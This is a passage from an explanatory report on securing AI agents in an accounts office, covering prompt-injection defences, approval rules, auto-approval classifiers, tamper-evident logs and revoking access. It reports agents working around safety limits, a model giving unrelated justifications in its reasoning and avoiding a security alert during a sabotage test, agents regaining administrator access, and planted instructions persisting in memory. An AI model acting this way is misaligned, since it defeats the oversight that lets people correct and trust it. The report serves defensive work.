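Li and colleagues found a different weakness in AgentDojo. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it starts, so a defence can score well by making the agent stick to its first plan. Their benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks that all require replanning, and combines them with planted instructions to make 560 test cases. The tasks average about seven steps, compared with three and a half in AgentDojo. The outside material also includes useful instructions, such as a notice on a checkout page that the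 agent must log in first.

Nearly all of the ten leading defences tested on AgentDyn either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL completed far fewer tasks because it relies on the initial plan. Progent also completed far fewer, which Li and colleagues attribute to accurate policies being harder to write when the agent has more tools.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent and a CaMeL-style control with five models that worked through a command line, using 200 combinations of attack and task for each set-up. Neither defence produced a statistically significant reduction in attack success. Progent also cut task success by 64 to 75 per cent, relative to the undefended agent, on three of the four models measured. These results apply only to the versions that the testers adapted for the command line. But the command line is a hard case for Progent's approach anyway,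 because a single line of text can do almost anything, and a rule about tool names does little to restrict it.

An accounts office is closer to the conditions in which these defences worked, because its payment tool takes a supplier, an amount and an account, and most invoices follow the same few steps. Agents that investigate price disputes or repair software have to change their plans as they learn more, so the AgentDyn results are a better guide to how much a strict policy would hinder them.

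### Who writes the task's policy?

A phone app's developer can decide in advance which permissions the app needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent's task has no developer, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. The policy that sets the agent's permissions has to come from a person, a model or a record of past use.

People know things that a request leaves out, such as a ban on paying new suppliers in their first week. But they can't write a new policy for each of sixty invoices a day, so they tend to write general rules. Noyan wrote three by hand to stop dangerous combinations of permissions. One prevented agents in most departments from both reading a database and making web requests. When Noyan removed the model that predicts each task's needs and applied the rules to all the permissions a role allowed, the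 rules blocked 6, 22 and 31 per cent of legitimate tasks in three departments.

Of the 57 tasks blocked, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair. The agent held both only because its role included them. Noyan proposes enforcing such rules during the run, when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other, but has not tested this.

Hand-written policies can also be wrong. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that it is difficult to confirm that even a simple policy permits only what its author intended. A model can make the same kind of mistake when it writes a policy. If asked to let developers read project files, it might permit everything whose name starts with "project-" when the files are all in the folder "project-data".

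A model can write a policy in seconds, but it makes many errors when nothing checks its work. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that wrote each policy in one attempt made errors in 62.5 per cent of the policies for denying access. It also left out the necessary condition in 60 per cent of the policies that depended on who owned a record, and in 44 per cent of those that depended on a record's status. A typical mistake was to turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. The same mistake would let the invoice agent read any supplier's contract when it needs only Northgate's.

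Checking the syntax doesn't solve this. *Reparo* (2026) describes a repair step that made nearly every model-written policy valid, but the policies matched the intended decisions less often as those decisions combined more conditions. Both tests used general access policies, whereas Progent's model writes narrower policies for a single request. Progent's low attack rates suggest that models do better on the narrower job, at least when the request is clear and there are few tools.

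An agent's own choices are a poor guide to how much access it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30 per cent of the time. Instructions to use as little access as possible help some models more than others. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), two versions of a model received the same written rules, and the version trained to follow them completed tasks safely 34 percentage points more often. An organisation that puts the rules only in the prompt is therefore relying on the model having been trained to follow them.

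The third source is the agent's history. *AgentGuardian* (2026) records an agent's tool calls during a trial period and derives a policy from them, covering the order in which tools are called and the values they receive. This suits repetitive work such as entering invoices, but it can miss legitimate actions that are rare. If the agent needs the contract store in ten random weeks of the year, a four-week trial has about a 41 per cent chance of including none of them, and the resulting policy would then block the contract store.

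The agent's past behaviour may also have been wrong. If the agent opened the payroll folder during the trial and nobody noticed, the policy could treat that as normal. *Pincer* (2026) also uses past tool calls to guide decisions, but treats the record as untrusted because an attacker may have influenced it, for instance through file names.

Rules from one source can be corrected using another. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, then uses records of harmless tasks to find rules that are too strict and records of successful attacks to find missing conditions. Code enforces the corrected rules. Progent also lets an organisation write lasting rules by hand, which a model's policy for a particular task can't override. The accounts office could use such a rule to forbid all changes to bank details and let the model decide which supplier and amount each task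 covers. If the model made a mistake, the agent could still pay the wrong invoice, but it couldn't redirect the supplier's future payments.

None of this proves that a policy is right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. If the model writes "any account" where Omar meant the account ending 381, Progent will enforce that broader rule.

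### When every step is permitted

An agent can cause harm by combining actions that it is correctly permitted to take. Suppose Omar asks the agent to find out why Northgate's price has risen and to write to the company about it. The agent reads a rival paper supplier's contract to compare prices, then quotes the rival's confidential price in its email to Northgate. The task requires reading suppliers' contracts and emailing Northgate, and Omar and the agent are each allowed to do both. A rule that checks the recipient's address would not stop the email, because Northgate is the right recipient.

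To stop that email, the context check must include what the agent has already read. CaMeL's labels could do this, because they would not list Northgate as a permitted reader of the rival's price. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps a history of the session and checks each new action against it. In one example, the monitor blocks an external email because it contains both secret data and untrusted content.

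An agent can also take actions in the wrong order. It might pay Northgate before checking that the paper arrived, or never check at all. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL examines the whole plan before the first tool call and can enforce rules such as "no payment before a delivery check" or "every dispute the agent opens must eventually be closed". They tested it on seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team's agent, including one that cut off a computer without human approval. It caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. That gap was predictable because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. The method also needs a complete plan in advance, which an agent investigating a price dispute may not have.

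A context check would also have to keep a running total, because thirty payments of £4,000 each stay below the agent's £5,000 limit but come to £120,000, more than twice what Omar could pay in one transaction. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents in a simulated financial system devised multi-step ways around its safety limits without being told to.

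Permissions help least when the agent has to choose between legitimate options. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop an attacker from persuading an agent to prefer one valid product over another, and they left two attacks of this kind out of their AgentDojo tests. An accounts office, for example, might have only enough cash this week to pay one of two genuine invoices. Northgate has printed a warning in bold on its invoice that late payment will halt deliveries. The other supplier's invoice has no warning, although its contract carries a heavy penalty for late payment. Permissions can't keep the agent from wrongly choosing Northgate, because it needs the same permissions to pay either supplier.

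## When should a person approve an agent's action?

An accounts office has enough money to pay only one of two suppliers this week. It can let its agent choose, or have the agent ask Omar, the payments manager. Asking takes Omar's time, and he may approve a request without checking it, so the office has to decide which actions are worth asking him about.

### Four ways to involve a person

Omar could approve each action, so the agent waits for his approval before it opens a contract, sends an email or makes a payment. He could instead approve a plan, and the agent would carry out the listed steps alone. A plan takes less time to approve, but Omar approves it before the agent has read the invoices. If the agent finds something that calls for a step that isn't in the plan, it should ask him before taking it.

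The office could also require approval only for listed kinds of action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such a rule for coding agents on a scientific computing platform. The agents may edit files in the user's own work folders without asking, but they need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory or to submit a workflow. Finally, Omar could let the agent act without prior approval and watch it work, ready to stop it.

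The clerk who runs an attended bot supervises it by watching. Nobody watches an unattended bot such as ap-entry-01, but its reviewers have in effect approved a plan that it can't depart from. An agent can depart from its plan, so an office that runs one unattended may still want a person to approve a few of its actions. If large payments need approval and the agent reaches one at six in the morning, it has to hold that payment until Omar arrives and process the other invoices in the meantime.

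### What approval costs

Suppose the invoice agent makes 500 tool calls a day and Omar needs 20 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take him about 2.8 hours. If only ten of the calls are irreversible and only those need his approval, he would spend a little over three minutes.

An ordinary list of safe commands achieves only part of that saving. *Aegis OS* (2026) examines 28,087 tool calls from 52 real coding-agent sessions and finds that a typical list would still have interrupted the user on 28.5 per cent of the calls. The paper proposes a competing system, so there was an incentive to choose a list that performs poorly.

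| What the agent asks about | Requests a day | Review time at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 500 | 2.8 hours |
| Calls that a typical list doesn't cover | 143 | 48 minutes |
| Irreversible calls only | 10 | 3 minutes |

Ten irreversible calls in 500 may be a high estimate. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 0.8 per cent of about a million tool calls appeared irreversible, or about four in 500. But a Claude model classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, where users can undo most changes. An agent that mostly writes to suppliers would make a higher share of irreversible calls.

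Twenty seconds is also an assumption. People in one experiment, described below, took about eight seconds per request, but Omar would need much longer than twenty to compare an invoice with its contract. If he spent five minutes on each of the ten irreversible calls, he would still finish in 50 minutes.

### Which actions should wait for a yes?

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact and reversibility. It wants the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An agent making that decision might classify a risky payment as routine.

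Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on the surrounding systems, for example on whether there is a backup the agent can't reach. The value at stake matters too, but a limit on single payments needs a limit on the daily total as well, to catch large payments split into smaller ones. Actions that reach outside the organisation deserve more caution because they are harder to correct than an entry in the office's own ledger. For example, the office can't take back a confidential price once a supplier has seen it.

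A change to permissions can remove every other safeguard, and it can look like an ordinary file edit. *PegasusAI Studio* requires approval for edits outside the work folders because a file there could hold the agent's own permission settings. The Australian Signals Directorate would not let agents change their own privileges at all.

For the invoice agent, the office might settle on these rules:

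| Action | Reason | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Create a draft invoice | A clerk can delete it | No approval |
| Pay an £80 invoice | Hard to recover, but small | No approval, up to a daily total |
| Pay a £4,200 invoice | Hard to recover | Approval |
| Email a supplier about a price | Nobody can recall it | Approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Redirects all later payments | Approval, after a phone call to the supplier |
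| Delete audit records | Could hide other actions | Hold until a person has reviewed the request |
| Widen its own permissions | Could remove the other limits | Refuse |

### Do people catch dangerous requests?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of its permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These figures don't by themselves prove carelessness, because a careful user would also accept 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless. Users reject far more of the plans that Claude Code presents, 39 per cent, but rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily avert a danger, because they may simply dislike the approach.

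Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones.

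The testers had less reason to be careful than most employees, because they worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and used the result to justify replacing the prompts with automated approval.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) reports an independently funded experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these oversteps. They took 142 seconds to get through the whole simulated day, so fatigue is unlikely to explain why they allowed the rest.

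This is far better than the testers' 13.6 per cent, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that gave the recipient, the data or the amount, whereas the testers read commands. More than a third of Yan's requests were unwanted, so participants had more reason to expect a bad one. The seven actions were also not all dangerous. One was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people approved and some users might welcome.

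A second group in Yan's experiment set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They blocked a smaller share of overreach than the group that reviewed each action, by about 20 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Yet all the groups reported feeling in control. An office should use "never" for anything its agent has no reason to do, rather than rely on a person to refuse it later.

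The simulated day involved no real money or data. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among the first participants, who were all randomly assigned.

Software practitioners report the same habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 per cent approved by default and 33.6 per cent had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse.

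### Does watching work better?

As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them, which is how Anthropic interprets its February 2026 data on Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

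However, the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32 per cent), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The data cover a single company's product, and its default settings steered new users towards approving each action.

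A smaller study, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), tested watching more directly by having people supervise agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. But they focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page, and some missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Watching is therefore a poor safeguard against an action that takes seconds and can't be undone, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

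Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but the experiments support its argument on this point. Neither experiment tested asking a person to approve ten irreversible actions a day, so the results aren't evidence against doing that.

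### Letting a second model decide

Companies increasingly have another model approve an agent's actions. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. Its first stage gives a quick answer and leans towards blocking. If that answer is to block, a second stage reasons about the action at more length and makes the final decision.

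The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the material the agent has read because it may contain planted instructions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user what to do. If the run is unattended, it ends instead.

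The classifier's results vary greatly with the test. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and Anthropic then strengthened it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on an outside test that used deliberately ambiguous requests.

| Test of auto mode | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 calls | 0.4% false alarms |
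| Real cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 52 actions | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% missed |
| The dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 1,053 commands | 11% missed |
| Apollo Research's attacks | Not stated | 12% missed before strengthening, 7% after |
| Ambiguous requests, as Machine Heart reports | 128 scenarios | 81% missed |

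At the first rate, an agent that made 500 calls a day would face about two false alarms daily. The 17 per cent comes from roughly nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the tester experiment, which matters because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands. Part of the 81 per cent comes from file edits that never reach the classifier, so the figure measures the whole approval system, not just the model's judgement.

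In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a user who says "clear this week's invoices" may not have agreed to let the agent pay them.

Automated approval scales because a classifier can check the five-hundredth call as closely as the first. In the tester experiment, the classifier's success rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. Automated approval also interrupts people less. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, says its automated review interrupts the user at least once in about 7 per cent of the chats that use it, though this figure doesn't measure how many dangerous actions get through.

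The main objection is that the agent and the classifier may make the same mistakes. In auto mode, both are Claude models, and their similar training could lead both to read "clear" as permission to pay. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier keeps the agent from passing on its mistake, but the classifier could still make the same one on its own. None of the rates in the table measures this. One could test it directly by giving the same actions to classifiers from several developers and comparing what they miss.

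People and models can miss the same dangerous actions too. In the tester experiment, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Yan tested a different combination, in which a model decided which actions to send to a person. The model sent all seven unwanted actions, and people approved them 46 per cent of the time.

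Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Later versions start in auto mode on every plan that offers it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly accepts approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, but wants a person's approval as well when the stakes are high.

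### What the approver has to see

If Omar sees only "Allow pay_invoice?", his yes means very little. He might learn enough from this request:

> Pay Northgate Paper £4,200 into the account ending 774? Your instruction named the account on file, which ends in 381. The new number comes from an email received today. Nobody can recall the payment after 4 p.m.

The ledger's software, not the agent, should write the approval request from the actual payment details and link to the invoice and the email, because a hijacked agent could describe the new account as the usual one. The approval should also cover only this payment. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had approved an action expecting the agent to do one thing, but it did another.

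Salerno and colleagues recommend making clear whether an action is reversible, and separating what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may be tired. Users need a way to reject a whole approach. If Omar refuses the payment to the account ending 774, the agent shouldn't then propose two payments of £2,100.

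The approver also needs time to check each request and the freedom to refuse it. A clearer screen won't help much if they have to get through 143 requests before lunch, or if their manager complains about every delay.

### Who is responsible for a careless yes?

The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to assign clear responsibility for an agent's errors, but leaves them to decide who bears it. Suppose Omar approves the payment to the account ending 774 and the money goes to a thief. If he saw the warning about the new account and had time to phone Northgate, he is responsible for a poor decision.

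If Omar saw only a tool's name, in his hundredth request that morning, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the process and to the official who accepted its risk, because they could have predicted that he would stop reading. The agent's sponsor remains accountable for the agent in either case, and adding an approval button shouldn't shift that accountability to Omar. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs a record of what Omar saw as well as what he clicked.

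## What must be logged, and how is access withdrawn?

A log of actions and times is usually enough for a scripted bot, because the reasons for its actions are in the script. If ap-entry-01 moves an invoice to the clerk's folder, an investigator can open the script and find the rule that sends invoices with blank fields there. This works only if the office has kept the invoice and the version of the script that ran.

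An agent has no fixed rule that someone can look up to explain why it acted. It might move an invoice because a field was blank, because it misread the due date, or because it followed an instruction hidden in the invoice. A log that lists only actions doesn't show which of these happened.

### One complete entry

Suppose Omar approved the payment of £4,200 to the account ending 774, and the money went to a thief. A full entry for that payment might look like this:

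```json
{
  "entry": 48213,
  "time": "2026-12-07T10:42:19Z",
  "run": "invoice-agent/3107",
  "user": "omar",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "agent_version": "4.2",
  "model_version": "supplier-model-2026-11-18",
  "instruction": "Pay Northgate Paper's invoice for £4,200 into the account ending 381",
  "data_read": [
    { "source": "ledger, invoice NP-1182", "origin": "internal", "hash": "9c41..." },
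    { "source": "email received 08:55", "origin": "outside", "hash": "e07b..." }
  ],
  "tool_call": {
    "tool": "pay_invoice",
    "supplier": "Northgate Paper",
    "amount_gbp": 4200,
    "account_ending": "774"
  },
  "policy": {
    "version": "payments-12",
    "decision": "ask a person",
    "reason": "account differs from instruction"
  },
  "approval": {
    "by": "omar",
    "screen_shown": "d2f8...",
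    "shown_at": "10:42:14",
    "answered_at": "10:42:18",
    "answer": "approve"
  },
  "result": { "status": "paid", "bank_reference": "BR-20931" },
  "previous_entry": "51ae..."
}
```

The short codes are hashes, digital fingerprints that match stored copies of the email, the invoice and Omar's screen. Real software would probably write several linked entries, since the approval and the result come after the request.

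| Part of the entry | What an investigator couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|
| User | Who asked for the payment |
| Agent and model version | Whether the trouble began with an update |
| Instruction | Whether the agent departed from what Omar asked |
| Data read | Where the number ending 774 came from |
| Tool call and parameters | Which account the agent tried to pay |
| Policy decision | Whether a rule failed or nobody had written one |
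| Approval | Whether Omar saw the warning, and for how long |
| Result | Whether the money left |

The investigator learns from this entry that the new account number probably came from an outside email, and that a rule flagged the change and referred it to Omar. He approved it four seconds later, too soon for him to have phoned Northgate. The stored copy of his screen would show whether the warning was on it.

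*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If the office requires approval for changed bank details but its log omits approvals, nobody can tell afterwards whether staff followed the rule. Existing logs often have this gap. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed agents' logs through an automatic rule checker and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included times.

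The log should also include failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found wording that got past the check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to record rejected plans. When several agents work together, it makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' records coherent.

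"Data read" is harder to record than it looks, because the text given to the model changes during a long task. When that text grows too long, the agent's software replaces older parts with a summary. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept on average only 17 per cent of the user's constraints. If Omar had written "phone the supplier before using a new account", a summary might have dropped that instruction before the agent reached Northgate's invoice. The log should therefore record the text the model was given at each step, as well as what Omar typed at the start.

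### Can anyone trust the log?

An agent that can write to its own log can erase the evidence of a mistake or an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents in isolated environments without write access to logs. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, NIST's cybersecurity centre has also called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

Nian and colleagues rank log protection at four levels. At the lowest, someone can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, an append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, each entry in a hash chain contains the hash of the one before it, like the last field in Omar's entry, so changing an old entry breaks its link to the next. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them. Checking each call before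 it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or about four seconds a day for an agent that makes 500 calls a day.

These methods protect a log entry only after it is written, and the entry may already be false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the records of the coding agent aider, then made aider's software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

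Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, omitted some of the model's tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. It had rejected these calls, for instance because the model sent several at once, and recorded neither the calls nor the rejections. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

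Reading records more carefully doesn't help much in detecting alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and tested whether three models could tell the altered copies from the originals. The best model flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the originals.

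Dai and colleagues got far better results by keeping a second log outside the agent's software. The second log covered what passed to and from the model and what the agent did to its environment. By comparing the two logs, they detected 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tests used coding tasks, but the method should also work in an accounts office, which already has part of a second log. The ledger and the bank each record the agent's requests independently, so if a payment were missing from the agent's log, the bank's records would reveal the omission. Neither would show what the agent had read, though the company that supplies the model might have a copy of that text.

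### Privacy and storage

A log detailed enough to explain every action is itself sensitive. The invoice agent's log would include sole traders' home addresses and suppliers' confidential prices, and poorly written software might also copy working access tokens into it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log is a high-value target for this reason.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping keyed hashes of fixed identifiers in the main log and the full text in an encrypted store that fewer people can open. Computing a keyed hash requires a secret. If the log used ordinary hashes, a thief could recover a bank account number by hashing every possible number until one matched.

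Structured entries take up little space. Omar's entry is about a kilobyte, and Shah and Kathrotia assume 512 bytes per event in their estimate. At a kilobyte each, entries for 500 calls a day come to less than 200 megabytes a year. The text the model reads takes up much more. If the office saved 200 kilobytes of it for every call, it would need 100 megabytes a day, or about 36 gigabytes a year.

Storing that is fairly inexpensive for one agent, but finding anything in it is harder. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that much of this data is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. A model often receives nearly the same text on consecutive calls, so the office can store each document once and refer to it by its hash. It can also delete the full text before the log entries, but if an agent saves something to its long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia want the office to keep the original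 text for as long as that memory exists.

### Does written reasoning explain an action?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what developers call a chain of thought. Suppose the reasoning before Omar's payment reads "Northgate has changed banks, so the current details are the ones in today's email". The investigator then knows to check that email, but can't rely on the reasoning as they would on a script, because it doesn't prove that the email caused the choice.

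OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer, usually another model, can work out what a model is doing from its reasoning and other output. Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there.

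Part of the decline appeared in ordinary tests, where nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of this to shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, that left out the evidence an observer needed. When Astra wrote more, the gap with Sol mostly closed, but not in every test. In two of them, one about destructive actions, the testers changed something in the model's surroundings and its answers shifted as a result, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the change. An investigator who relied on such reasoning would miss the real cause.

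OpenAI also tested whether models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word), Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. When told not to reason about a history question, Astra once wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

The findings on deliberate evasion come largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could use unrelated text to hide the reasoning that a hard task requires, and found it less likely than Sol to break security restrictions. In the ordinary tests, monitors that received the model's reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that received only its actions. An organisation should therefore log both the reasoning and the actions, although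 some suppliers may provide only a summary of the reasoning.

Later models' reasoning could be harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that can repeat internal processing without writing out each step. They worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque.

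A better way to test an explanation is to change the supposed cause. The investigator could rerun Omar's payment twenty times in a sandbox with the email and twenty times without it. If the agent chose the account ending 774 only when the email was present, that would be much stronger evidence that the email caused the choice than a sentence in the agent's reasoning. The test is possible only if the log includes the original instruction, the data and the model version, and the supplier still offers that version.

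### Cutting off the agent

If the bank phones at 11:00 to report the theft while the invoice agent is still paying suppliers, staff have six things to do.

1. **Stop the process.** The custodian halts the program, keeping a copy of its current state for the investigation. This won't stop a thief who holds one of its tokens.
2. **Revoke its tokens.** These include refresh tokens, which let an application obtain new access tokens without asking Omar to sign in again. If staff revoke only the access token, the software can replace it within seconds.
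3. **Disable the identity.** An administrator blocks "invoice-agent" in the identity system and removes its rights in the ledger, the contract store and the mailbox.
4. **Rotate shared secrets.** Staff replace any password or key the agent could have read, even if it belongs to another program. Everything else that uses the secret will stop working until it has the new one.
5. **Stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs.** A contract agent may still be working on a request from the invoice agent, using a separate token that the second step doesn't necessarily cancel. The agent may also have scheduled a payment for 2 a.m. under a different account.
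6. **Check what the agent created.** Staff look for new accounts, keys, mail-forwarding rules, files and saved memories.

The last step is easy to skip because the agent already appears to be off. At OpenAI, agents in a later test regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Planted instructions can also persist in an agent's memory. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions planted there, and recalled them later on other websites. If the office gave the invoice agent's memory to its replacement, the replacement could recall planted instructions in the same way.

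The order of the steps depends on the threat. If someone is using a stolen token from elsewhere, staff should revoke the tokens first. The office can prepare one command that carries out the first three steps together. GSA recommends regular drills for such incidents.

Someone also has to start the process of withdrawing access. OpenAI monitors its internal use of Astra with a system that alerts people who can stop the work. But when OpenAI tested Astra by telling it to sabotage the company's services, the model sometimes avoided setting off the highest-priority alert, which pages the security team. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, so that containment doesn't have to wait for a person.

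### How the ledger learns of the revocation

Revoking a token at the authorisation server doesn't necessarily stop the ledger from accepting it, because many tokens are signed so that a service can check them without contacting the server. Packt's *Managing tokens*, a guide to the sign-in software Keycloak, explains that a service that checks tokens this way may keep accepting a token after its session has ended. There are four common remedies.

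| Method | How the ledger finds out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The token contains an end time | It works until then |
| Revocation list | It checks each token against a list of cancelled ones | Its copy of the list may be old |
| Check at each call | It asks the authorisation server every time | Slower, and work stops if the server does |
| Shared signals | The identity system sends it a message | Both systems must support the message, and the ledger must act on it |

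Staff can also replace the key that signs the tokens. Once services stop trusting the old key, they reject every token it signed, including those of other agents and employees, so this method suits an emergency in which someone has stolen the signing key.

Shared signals are the newest of the four. Before them, according to IT Brief UK, systems that relied on another organisation's sign-in could not receive security updates after a user logged in, which could leave a session exposed for days or weeks. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved a set of standards for sending these updates in September 2025. One of them, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), covers "human or robotic users". With these signals, the identity system could notify the ledger, the contract store and the mail server at once that the invoice agent's session had ended.

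The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes messages about revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet security rules. The standard lets a service reduce access when it receives one of these messages, but the service decides how to respond. A product doesn't have to support all three, so a buyer should ask whether it ends an agent's session when it receives a message that the session has been revoked.

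US guidance is still developing. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is a NIST draft for agencies and cloud providers, published in December 2025. Its recommendations include replacing signing keys automatically and providing a way to revoke specific tokens, according to *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026), which compares the draft with Keycloak. According to KPMG's summary of the draft, further guidance tailored to AI agents will follow.

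### How many more calls can the agent make?

If an agent makes *r* calls a second and its access lasts another *t* seconds after staff decide to end it, it can make *r* × *t* further calls. At two calls a second:

| Access lasts another | Calculation | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 × 300 | 600 |
| 60 minutes | 2 × 3,600 | 7,200 |
| 4 hours, GSA's limit for suspending a compromised credential | 2 × 14,400 | 28,800 |

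The figures in the first two rows are for a token issued just before the decision. On average, about half the token's life would remain, which would halve those figures. If the ledger checks with the authorisation server at each call, only requests already in progress can get through.

With five-minute tokens, an agent must request twelve new tokens an hour for each service instead of one. It will also stop working soon after the authorisation server fails. Checking every call would add 7,200 checks an hour at this call rate. The accounts office could combine the methods, using five-minute tokens for reading invoices and a fresh check before each payment.

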